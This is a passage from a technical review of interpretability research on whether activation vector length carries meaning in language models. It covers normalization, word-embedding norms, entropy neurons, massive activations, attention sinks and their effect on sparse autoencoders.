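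Peri-LN also limits what a layer can write, because it normalizes each block's output. Apart from the effect of the learned gains, a block cannot make its whole update twice as long for one token as for another. The block can write one feature more strongly only by writing others more weakly. A magnitude code would then depend on ratios both when a block writes it and when a later block reads it. The length of the stream can still vary between inputs, and Aparin and Gaintseva found that it varied more in Gemma 2 than in the Llama and Qwen models.

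Some newer designs are meant to keep early layers' contributions from fading. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the problem as dilution, in which each layer's share shrinks as the sum grows. *Attention Residuals* (Chen et al., 2026) replaces the plain sum with a weighted one whose weights depend on the input, so a later layer can give an early output more weight. This made output sizes more uniform across depth in a 48-billion-parameter model. But *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the design's additional normalization produced larger outliers in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters.

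*Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) instead groups Pre-LN layers into blocks and normalizes the stream after each one. Figliolia and Millidge track the stream's length separately and scale each update to match it, so an update turns a long stream as much as a short one. In their comparisons, streams in standard models reached lengths up to 120 times greater than in this design. The new design also trained better, especially in the deepest models. A code that depended on the stream's overall length would have to work quite differently in each of these architectures.

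### Changing direction and length by equal amounts

In February 2026, Vardhan and Teja, in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tried to compare the importance of direction and length directly. They either rescaled an activation vector h or rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. Both changes moved h by the same distance δ. For rescaling, this requires a factor of 1 ± δ/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the vector's length. For rotation, it requires an angle of

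θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

A vector of length 20 and a δ of 5 therefore give a factor of 0.75 or 1.25, or a rotation of 14 degrees.

Most of the experiments used Pythia-410M, a 24-layer LayerNorm model with typical activation lengths of 15 to 25. Vardhan and Teja changed every token's vector at layers 8 to 15 and measured the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) on 281 Wikipedia sentences. They also measured how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in 200 pairs testing subject–verb agreement. Without any change, the loss was 4.11 and the agreement accuracy was 89.5%.

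| δ | Loss increase, rescaled | Loss increase, rotated | Agreement accuracy, rescaled | Agreement accuracy, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At δ = 1, rotation increased the loss 43 times as much as rescaling did. This fits the scale invariance of LayerNorm. Rotation changes the next layer's input immediately, whereas rescaling matters only once later layers add their updates to a residual stream with the wrong norm.

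The agreement results are more surprising because rescaling did more damage there. Vardhan and Teja propose that length encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, but the correlation between the two was only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. Accuracy depends only on which of two sentences is more probable, so making both much less probable can increase the loss without affecting accuracy.

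Vardhan and Teja also tried to trace the damage by restoring parts of the original computation. Restoring attention outputs undid 28% of the loss increase from rotation and 15% of that from rescaling. Restoring LayerNorm outputs undid 14% and 30%, respectively. They conclude that direction acts more through attention and length more through LayerNorm. However, in OPT-1.3B, another LayerNorm model, restoring attention helped more after rescaling.

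The loss results also differ between models. At δ = 2, rotation did 23 times as much damage as rescaling in Pythia-410M, 57 times as much in Pythia-1.4B and 33 times as much in OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization is responsible. But RMSNorm removes overall length just as LayerNorm does, and one model isn't enough to separate its effect from the many other differences between TinyLlama and Pythia.

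A simpler possibility is that the same δ was a much larger change for TinyLlama. If δ is greater than a vector's length, the factor 1 − δ/‖h‖ is negative, and "rescaling" reverses the vector's direction. Vardhan and Teja give typical lengths only for Pythia-410M, so we can't confirm or rule out this explanation. The same problem affects their largest change in Pythia-410M, since shrinking by a δ of 20 reverses any vector shorter than 20.

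The rotations and rescalings are also equal in size only at layer 8. Because the experiment repeats them at each of the next seven layers, the differences accumulate. At δ = 5, rotation had moved vectors 35.9 from their original positions by layer 15, while rescaling had moved them only 12.7. The large loss ratios therefore partly reflect the larger total disturbance from rotation. A fairer comparison would change one layer at a time, by a fixed fraction of each vector's length. To test for magnitude coding, it would also have to change only the vector's projection on one chosen direction.

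## Vector length as a sign of word frequency, information and confidence

Researchers first interpreted vector length in word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. Most users ignore length and compare words by direction alone, because this works better. Schakel and Wilson (2015) proposed in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* that length and frequency together measure a word's significance. They trained word2vec, a small network that learns vectors by predicting words from their neighbours, on about 29,000 abstracts in theoretical physics.

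The names of the months show how frequency and context both affect vector length. In these abstracts, most months appear only in the dates of conferences and schools, so their contexts are nearly the same. Among these months, length rises with frequency, from 3.83 for a month that occurs 11 times to 5.95 for June, which occurs 73 times. "May" occurs 2,229 times but has a length of only 2.23, because it is usually a verb and appears in many unrelated contexts. These contexts pull the vector in different directions during training, so they partly cancel out. The same cancellation gives "the" a length of 1.49, although it is the most frequent word. Across the whole vocabulary, length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell.

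In ordinary text, frequent words also tend to have more varied contexts. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) separated the effects of frequency and context by editing the training text. They replaced each occurrence of a word such as "squad" with one of several invented words, each about half as frequent as the one before. The invented words shared the same contexts, and the more frequent ones had longer vectors. In a second experiment, the invented words were equally frequent, but each had a larger share of its occurrences scattered at random through the text than the one before. Vector length fell roughly linearly as this share grew. Direction changed only moderately until all the occurrences were random, at which point the vector was almost perpendicular to the original.

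Random contexts therefore mostly shorten a word's vector without changing its direction, as one would expect if length represents intensity. However, direction also drifted with frequency. A word that Wilson and Schakel scattered entirely at random still had a vector of length 2.5, so any interpretation of length needs a better baseline for "no meaning" than zero.

### From length to information

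Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, derived what length should measure. Their quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the words that occur near w and the words in the corpus as a whole:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

The sum runs over all possible neighbours w′. The divergence is zero if seeing w reveals nothing about its neighbours, and it grows as the neighbours become more predictable.

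The derivation concerns skip-gram, the version of word2vec that predicts neighbours from a word. Skip-gram gives each word a vector u for its role as predictor and a vector v for its role as neighbour. If training succeeds perfectly, the probability of a neighbour has the form

p(w′|u) = q(w′) exp(u·v_w′ − ψ(u))

where q is a fixed base probability and ψ(u) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this an exponential family, and a softmax has the same form. The first derivative of ψ is η(u), the average neighbour vector under the predicted distribution. The second derivative is G, the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors. Averaging the log-ratio of the distributions at two points u₁ and u₂ gives their divergence:

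KL = (u₁ − u₂)·η(u₁) − ψ(u₁) + ψ(u₂)

The next step approximates ψ(u₂) by its second-order expansion around u₁:

ψ(u₂) ≈ ψ(u₁) + (u₂ − u₁)·η(u₁) + ½(u₂ − u₁)ᵀG(u₂ − u₁)

Substituting this into the divergence cancels everything except the last term, so 2KL ≈ (u₁ − u₂)ᵀG(u₁ − u₂). Now let u₁ be the vector u_w of the word w, and let u₂ be the point where the model predicts the overall word frequencies. Training does not provide that second point, but Oyama and colleagues show that the frequency-weighted average of all the word vectors, ū, approximates it in high dimensions. With the transformed vector ũ_w = G^½(u_w − ū), the result is

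2KL(w) ≈ ‖ũ_w‖²

Subtracting ū solves the problem with the origin by moving the zero point to a word that carries no information about its neighbours. Multiplying by G^½, a step similar to whitening, gives more weight to directions along which neighbour vectors differ, since only movement along those directions changes the predictions.

The approximation holds only near the average. In a one-dimensional model with two possible neighbours, equal base probabilities, and neighbour vectors of 1 and 0, u is the log-odds of the first neighbour, and G is ¼ at u = 0. At u = 1, twice the divergence is 0.22 and the approximation gives 0.25. At u = 4, twice the divergence is 1.21 and the approximation gives 4, because the squared length keeps growing as the divergence levels off towards its upper limit.

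In a corpus of 17 million words, the relation between squared length and divergence held well even for raw vectors, without centring or whitening. Among the 1,820 words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a linear fit on the divergence explained 83.1% of the variance in squared length. The negative log of a word's frequency and the entropy of its neighbours each explained only about 40%. After centring and whitening, the slope was 1.38, whereas the theory predicts 1.

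The words "the", "in" and "and" have the lowest divergence, at 0.04. "Dicrostonyx" (a genus of lemmings) and "stenella" (a genus of dolphins) are among the highest, at 10.3 and 10.2. Part of this contrast comes from small samples. Oyama and colleagues counted neighbours up to ten words away on each side, so a word that occurs once has at most 20 neighbours, and so small a sample looks distinctive whatever the word means.

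To estimate this error, they shuffled the corpus ten times and computed the divergences again. In a shuffled corpus of unlimited size every divergence would be zero, so whatever remains is an effect of sample size, and they subtracted its average. Retraining the vectors on shuffled text would have cost too much. For squared length they instead subtracted the third percentile among words of similar frequency. Both corrections made the measures more useful:

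| Task | Squared length, raw | Squared length, corrected | Divergence, raw | Divergence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns or verbs (AUC) | 0.656 | 0.842 | 0.651 | 0.826 |
| Proper nouns or adjectives (AUC) | 0.626 | 0.728 | 0.613 | 0.699 |
| Choosing the broader of two words, such as "cat" and "munchkin" (accuracy) | 59.5% | 68.8% | 57.2% | 64.4% |

The relation also depends on thorough training. On a much larger Wikipedia corpus, it held after 100 training passes but not after 10, when the vectors of rare words were still too short. Oyama and colleagues suspect that insufficient training also affected earlier work, including that of Schakel and Wilson. If so, the rise in vector length with frequency, up to 30 occurrences, reflects unfinished training more than word significance.

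### Why frequent words can have long or short vectors

In other embeddings, frequent words have the longest vectors. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, explain the difference by the prior that training assumes. They write the probability of a word w in a context c as

p(w|c) = π(w) exp(w·c) / Z(c)

where π(w) is the prior probability of the word and Z(c) makes the probabilities sum to one. An ordinary softmax loss assumes a uniform prior, so the dot product has to account for how common each word is. By their figures, "the" makes up about 5.9% of English text and "isotropy" about 0.0000035%. In a context that favours neither, the dot product for "the" must therefore exceed the one for "isotropy" by log(1.7 million), or about 14. Longer vectors for frequent words are a natural way to produce such gaps.

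If the prior already equals each word's frequency, the dot products in that context can be equal. Vectors then only have to express how a context changes a word's probability, and informative words get long vectors. Skip-gram has such a prior because it learns to distinguish real neighbours from random words, and it draws common words more often. Ordinary language models do not. Yokoi and colleagues cite evidence that frequent tokens have longer vectors in these models, although this evidence concerns vocabulary vectors, not activation vectors in the residual stream.

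A linear transformation can switch an embedding from one group to the other. Yokoi and colleagues whitened pretrained GloVe vectors in two ways, weighting all words equally or weighting each by its frequency. Among the 500 most frequent words, vector length rose with information content, −log p(w), after frequency-weighted whitening but not after equal weighting. Frequency weighting raised the score on a sentence similarity test from 46.2 to 66.9, while equal weighting raised it to 52.2. To tell whether a long vector belongs to a common word or an informative one, an observer therefore needs to know how the vectors were trained and processed.

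### Length and confidence in language models

The softmax at the end of a language model has the same form as the skip-gram model, so the derivation carries over. The squared length of the centred, whitened final vector should then measure how far the model's prediction for the next token departs from its average prediction. Oyama and colleagues tested this on 2,000 sentences, and the fit was much worse than for word vectors:

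| Model | R², raw vectors | R², whitened vectors |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

They still consider the relation approximately linear, partly because the cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers was above 0.8 in every case. But any two lists of positive numbers that vary little around their averages have a high cosine similarity, even if they are unrelated. The approximation may fail here because confident predictions lie far from the average prediction, as in the example with u = 4. Normalization may also have removed much of the variation in length before the vector was multiplied by the output matrix.

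The length of the vector that reaches the output matrix controls the model's confidence. The matrix turns this vector into logits, the scores that enter the softmax, with one for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are three tokens and no added constants, so that doubling the vector doubles every logit. Entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each token's probability, is high when the model is uncertain.

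| Final vector | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half length | 1, 0.5, 0 | 51%, 31%, 19% | 1.02 |
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.83 |
| Double length | 4, 2, 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 0.44 |

The first token remains the most likely throughout, and only the certainty changes. However, a model can't change its certainty simply by lengthening its residual stream, because the last normalization layer removes overall length.

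### Entropy neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes how some models use entropy neurons to get around the normalization. Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training usually penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

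Entropy neurons write into directions that have almost no effect on any logit. GPT-2 small has about a dozen of these among the 768 dimensions that its output matrix maps to 50,257 tokens. An entropy neuron adds length along them, and the final LayerNorm then shrinks the entire vector. For example, if the rest of the vector has length 10, adding an orthogonal component of length 17.3 doubles the total to 20. After normalization, the part that affects the logits is half as long as it would otherwise be, and the probabilities move from the second row of the table to the first. Qiu and colleagues' large coordinates rescale other features in much the same way, but an entropy neuron does so just before the output.

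Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average value and measuring the change in loss, first normally and then with LayerNorm's scaling factor held fixed. Fixing the factor made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

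When a passage of 100 tokens occurs twice in a row, GPT-2 small becomes very confident during the second copy. One entropy neuron becomes more active at the same time and reduces this confidence. Limiting the neuron to its average activation from the first copy reduced entropy by up to 70%. In natural text with short repeated phrases, the reduction was at most 20%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

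The neuron responds to signals from attention heads that detect repetition. Disabling the most important of these heads lowered the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average output on repeated text instead left the activation at about 8. Most of the signal therefore indicates that the text is repeating, regardless of which token comes next.

Models can also adjust confidence by changing the direction of the final vector instead of its length. Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons that do this by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which models tend to fall back on when they are uncertain.

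### Later evidence on entropy neurons

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the mechanism that entropy neurons depend on. They replaced the LayerNorms in GPT-2 models one at a time with versions that divide by a fixed number, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The neurons that Stolfo and colleagues had studied became inactive, as their explanation predicts. The loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, rose by only about 0.03, so either these neurons contribute little on average or fine-tuning produced a substitute.

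The average may hide their importance in unusual cases. On The Pile, a broad collection of text, the modified GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, but its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high mean to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences, and the problem disappeared when they excluded texts containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning data. A missing hedge would produce this pattern, but so would any other instability on unfamiliar tokens.

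They also measured the error caused by treating the final LayerNorm as fixed, a common shortcut for attributing logits to parts of a model. In GPT-2 small, the shortcut's estimates for attention heads were off by 49% of the average true effect. Changes in length therefore also affect the measured influence of ordinary components.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain why language models' confidence usually changes when developers train them to follow instructions. It found largely the same entropy neurons before and after this training, with similar weights. These findings don't rule out a change in how strongly earlier layers activate the neurons.

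*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) suggests that entropy neurons do more than adjust confidence. When a prompt contradicted what a model had learned in training, disabling these neurons switched the model between relying on the prompt and relying on its training more often than disabling random neurons did. Rescaling alone never changes which token is most probable, so if the models always chose that token, the neurons must also have affected the logits directly or worked through constants added after the rescaling.

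### Comparing lengths between models

A long vector in one model does not indicate more confidence than a short vector in another. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states and predictions of four small models answering questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Model | Mean length of hidden states | Mean output entropy | Mean change between tokens |
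|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 0.570 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 137 | 0.124 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 567 | 0.374 | 303 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,420 | 0.678 | 1,601 |

Gemma had by far the longest vectors and the least confident predictions, while the most confident model, DeepSeek, had the second-shortest vectors. Adeseye and colleagues conclude that length and entropy are partly independent. This is correct but limited, because four averages provide little evidence about length within one model. Each model has its own scale, and because layers normalize their inputs, a model could use vectors 100 times longer throughout without changing its predictions.

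The same problem affects their suggestion that larger changes between tokens go with higher uncertainty. Dividing each model's change by its mean vector length gives 0.74 for Llama, 0.49 for DeepSeek, 0.53 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemma. Gemma, the least confident model, therefore changes the least relative to its own scale. A useful test would compare tokens within one model and separate the part of the vector's length that affects the output matrix's result from the part that doesn't.

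### Which kind of code these are

In the skip-gram model, the length of a word vector reflects how much evidence the word gives about its neighbours. Doubling a centred vector doubles the amount by which the word shifts the log-odds between any two neighbours, so the model predicts the same neighbours with more confidence. Raw length is harder to interpret because it also depends on the word's frequency, so the same length can have several causes. This is the reverse of magnitude coding, in which one direction has different meanings at different lengths.

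The length of the final vector after normalization is an evidence code for the same reason. Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov (2026) provide related evidence from newer models in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, although they studied logits, not length. They gave four multimodal models tasks such as judging which of two stimuli was stronger, and the logits for the answers behaved like a measure of the probability of being correct. As the tasks got easier, this measure rose for correct answers and fell for wrong ones, whereas a code for the degree of a stimulus would rise in both cases. The signal also affected behaviour. When models could decline to answer, they withheld their least confident answers, which raised accuracy on the rest almost to the maximum.

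An experimenter who tracks only one token's probability could still mistake this kind of code for a magnitude code. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, the second token has a probability of 33% at zero length, 35% at the original length and 27% at double length. This probability rises and then falls, as it would under an interval readout, but only because the first token takes an increasing share. The log-odds between any two tokens change steadily in one direction, so they are safer to use in the monotonicity test.

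The component that an entropy neuron writes is an intensity code for uncertainty. A larger value means more hedging, whatever the next token is.

GPT-2 could be an exception because its final LayerNorm adds a learned shift after rescaling. The shift contributes a fixed amount to each logit, however short the rest of the vector becomes. For example, if the rescaled part gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the shift adds 1.5 to the third, the first token wins with 2 against 1.5. If an entropy neuron halves the rescaled part, the third token wins with 1.5 against 1. This is still evidence coding, with the shift acting as a prior that determines the top token when the evidence is weak. With other constants, though, a token could win at intermediate lengths but not at shorter or longer ones, as in the softmax example from *Codebook Features*, and that would be a magnitude code. Stolfo and colleagues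 found that removing entropy neurons from Llama 2 7B rarely changed the top token, but that model uses RMSNorm, which has no shift, so the result doesn't settle the question for GPT-2.

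## Massive activations

In the word embeddings of the previous section, informative words often had long vectors, but in a language model's residual stream, the longest vectors usually belong to tokens that carry little information, such as the first token of a text or a full stop. Nearly all of these vectors' length comes from massive activations, which are enormous, almost constant values in a few fixed coordinates.

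*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of massive activations. It counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 5.5% of the mean, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation of the largest was 1.1% of its mean.

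To test whether the models need these values, the researchers changed them at the layer where they first appear. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
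| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did not hurt the model's performance. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as biases, constants that the model needs but that hardly vary with the text.

### How a token acquires them

In most models, one or two early MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) write the massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that the residual stream then carries these activations through the middle layers, and a late block cancels them by writing nearly opposite values.

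The MLP blocks of these models multiply two linear projections of their input, one of which first passes through a smooth nonlinearity. The output can therefore grow with the square of a projection. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that one input coordinate can trigger this growth. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, whose value in one example was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. Random input vectors also produced massive activations if their largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in either of two other coordinates.

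The first token reliably acquires massive activations because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item of seven models in first position, and at least 98% of the items acquired massive activations. Full stops and line breaks acquire them for a similar reason, since they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

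### Attention sinks

An attention head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can attend to. A softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. An attention sink is a token that receives a large weight from many heads even though its content is irrelevant. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B.

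Normalization connects massive activations to attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive coordinates give the first token's vector a length of about 2,970. If all its other coordinates together have a length of 20, they make up only 0.7% of the normalized vector. Different tokens with massive activations are therefore almost the same after normalization and get almost the same key, and training can turn the queries of many heads towards that key. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens, and that the small angle between key and query produces the high attention weight.

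Attention sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. The first token's value vector is short, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the first token. They argue that heads idling in this way keep tokens from mixing too much. In the same model, replacing a word such as "greatest" with "best" changed the other tokens' vectors much more after they removed the special first token.

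A trained model can depend on massive activations for its attention sinks, but a model trained under other conditions can form sinks in another way. When Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, removed the first MLP block's output at the first token of LLaMA3 8B, the share of heads with a sink there fell from 85–100% to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalization after each block, as in Peri-LN. Its largest activation was 520 instead of 3,818, but its sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, barely changed (44.7% instead of 46.0%).

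Massive activations may also help during training. Because many later tokens attend to a sink, their gradients accumulate there. The gradient passing back through a normalization layer is inversely proportional to the vector's length, so a very long vector damps the accumulated gradient. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), adding another way to damp the gradients suppressed massive activations but kept the sinks, which supports this explanation.

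Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that a massive activation moves a vector away from the boundaries where neurons switch on or off, so small disturbances matter less. In a small GPT model, 59% of predictions survived an adversarial change to the input. Zeroing the four largest activations reduced this to 2%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it to 57%. Zeroing the largest four also lowered accuracy from 63% to 26%, so part of the effect could be general damage. The researchers also found massive activations in networks without attention, so attention sinks cannot be the only reason for them.

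### A switch, with one threshold

This can be called a magnitude code because distance along one fixed direction changes how later layers process a token. A token near zero is ordinary, while one near 2,970 is an attention sink. The change can be abrupt. Mao and colleagues varied coordinate 894 of the first token at the input of the MLP block that produces the massive activations. The first token received 89% of the attention in the next block when the coordinate was −2.5 or higher, and 46% when it was −7.5 or lower.

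However, massive activations work as a switch for one property, which a single threshold is enough to read. A magnitude code needs at least two nonzero levels with different meanings, and massive activations have only one. Larger values add no further meaning because normalization has already saturated. In the example above, cutting the massive component from 2,970 to 297 would lower its share of the vector only from 0.99998 to 0.998. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model without weight decay, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but its sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Small variations around the usual value don't matter either, since replacing the massive activations with their average left LLaMA2 almost unchanged.

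The experiment by Mao and colleagues is weaker evidence for a switch than its sharp step suggests, because they varied the trigger and not the massive activation. The sink also survived when they gave coordinate 894 the values it has at ordinary tokens, so other coordinates must help distinguish the first token. A more direct test would set the massive activation to a series of values between zero and its average and record the attention at each value.

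In diffusion transformers, which generate images by turning noise into a picture over many steps, the size of massive activations depends on the timestep. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that they grow steadily as the timestep falls towards zero, and *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adds that the text prompt has a negligible effect on them. Their size therefore tracks a quantity by degrees instead of acting as a switch, though the direction still has only one meaning. In language models that replace most attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute, size is a less reliable sign of an attention sink. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the token with the largest activation changes more often from layer to layer in these models.

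### What they do to sparse autoencoders

Even if massive activations have only one meaning, they can interfere with a search for other meanings. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, usually with five random seeds per model. Each SAE could use 64 latents per token.

The problem comes from the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activation vectors vary most. Variance grows with squared distance from the mean, so a few extreme tokens can dominate it. If one token in 100 has a projection of 2,970 onto PC1, the rest have zero, and all other directions together have a variance of 400, then PC1 accounts for 99.5% of the total variance. In the ten models, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9%.

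Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a latent as recurring if another run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. The last column of the table shows the results after they removed PC1 before training.

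| Model | Variance along PC1 | All latents that recur | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 that recur, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87% | 93.5% |

This seems to conflict with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which found that recurring latents carry most of the useful signal. But Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence across all latents. The correlation reverses only at the top of the ranking, where researchers usually look.

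TopK allows this because it limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are. Suppose PC1 is (1, 0, 0) and the SAE must reconstruct (10, 0, 0). One latent along PC1 with a value of 10 is enough. Two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each with a value of 10, also work because their second components cancel. Another run might learn (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87) instead. This pair gives the same reconstruction, but each of its latents has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with each latent in the first pair.

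The example also explains why such latents seem so important. Removing one of a pair leaves (5, 8.7, 0) or its mirror image, so the vector gains a large sideways component that the language model never produced. In four models, removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 latents, which left PC1 intact, did 88–100% as much damage as removing the latents completely. The measured importance of a latent therefore comes mostly from its sideways part no longer being cancelled by its partner's, and is weak evidence of what the latent represents.

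A penalty on the sum of the activation values favours the single latent, which has a total of 10, over the pair, which has a total of 20. In GPT-2, adding a small such penalty to TopK raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to 1,307, so the penalty did not simply leave one latent for PC1. The share of these latents that recurred rose from 3% to 72%. The L1 penalty that causes shrinkage therefore also helps determine which directions an SAE learns.

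PC1 distorts the usual measure of reconstruction too. If an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, and PC1 holds a share w of the variance, then

unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

For Qwen 2.5 7B, 1 − w, the fraction of variance outside PC1, is about 0.0011. The SAE missed 33% of that variance, but this is only 0.04% of the total, so the SAE appeared to explain 99.96%.

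To train without PC1, Delisle and Tan subtract each vector's projection on it, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the projection back to the output. At tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1, so removing PC1 frees latents to represent other directions. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction also did up to 44% less damage. However, the share of all latents that recur stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain why the most important latents are unstable, but not why SAEs in general are.

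For an existing SAE, excluding latents that are partly aligned with PC1 when ranking works nearly as well. Excluding the first token is less reliable. It lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen.

### Misleading lengths and angles

One massive coordinate can hide a change in the magnitude of the rest of the vector. In the LLaMA2-7B example, doubling the norm of the other coordinates from 20 to 40 raises the norm of the whole vector by less than 0.01%, while ordinary variation in the massive activation changes it by about 4%.

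A massive activation can also produce what looks like an effect of magnitude. If one token in a text has a norm of 2,970 and the others have norms of 20, the average norm is 168 for a text of 20 tokens and 50 for one of 100 tokens. Short texts would then seem to have larger norms, as would any kind of text that tends to be short, such as simple questions.

Massive activations can distort projections just as easily. If a probe direction has a component of only 0.01 along coordinate 1415, that coordinate adds about 26 to the projection at the first token, which is more than the length of an ordinary token's vector in this example. A histogram of projections would then have a second peak far from the first, with unrelated text in each, as expected from a magnitude code.

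Cosine similarity has the same problem. Suppose two vectors share a coordinate of 100, and their remaining components each have length 10 and point in opposite directions. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but without the shared coordinate it is −1. A researcher who finds two levels along a direction should therefore repeat the measurement without the massive coordinates, and separately without the tokens that carry them.

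## What happens as steering strength grows

Histograms and probes compare different inputs, so two levels along a direction may differ for reasons other than distance, such as massive activations or text length. Steering avoids this problem by changing the distance while keeping the input the same. But steering can push activations far beyond anything the model produces on its own, so a new behaviour at high strength does not prove that the direction has a second meaning.

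### Adding, clamping and units of strength

Experimenters who steer by adding αv to the residual stream often set v to the average activation on texts with some trait minus the average on texts without it (a difference of means).

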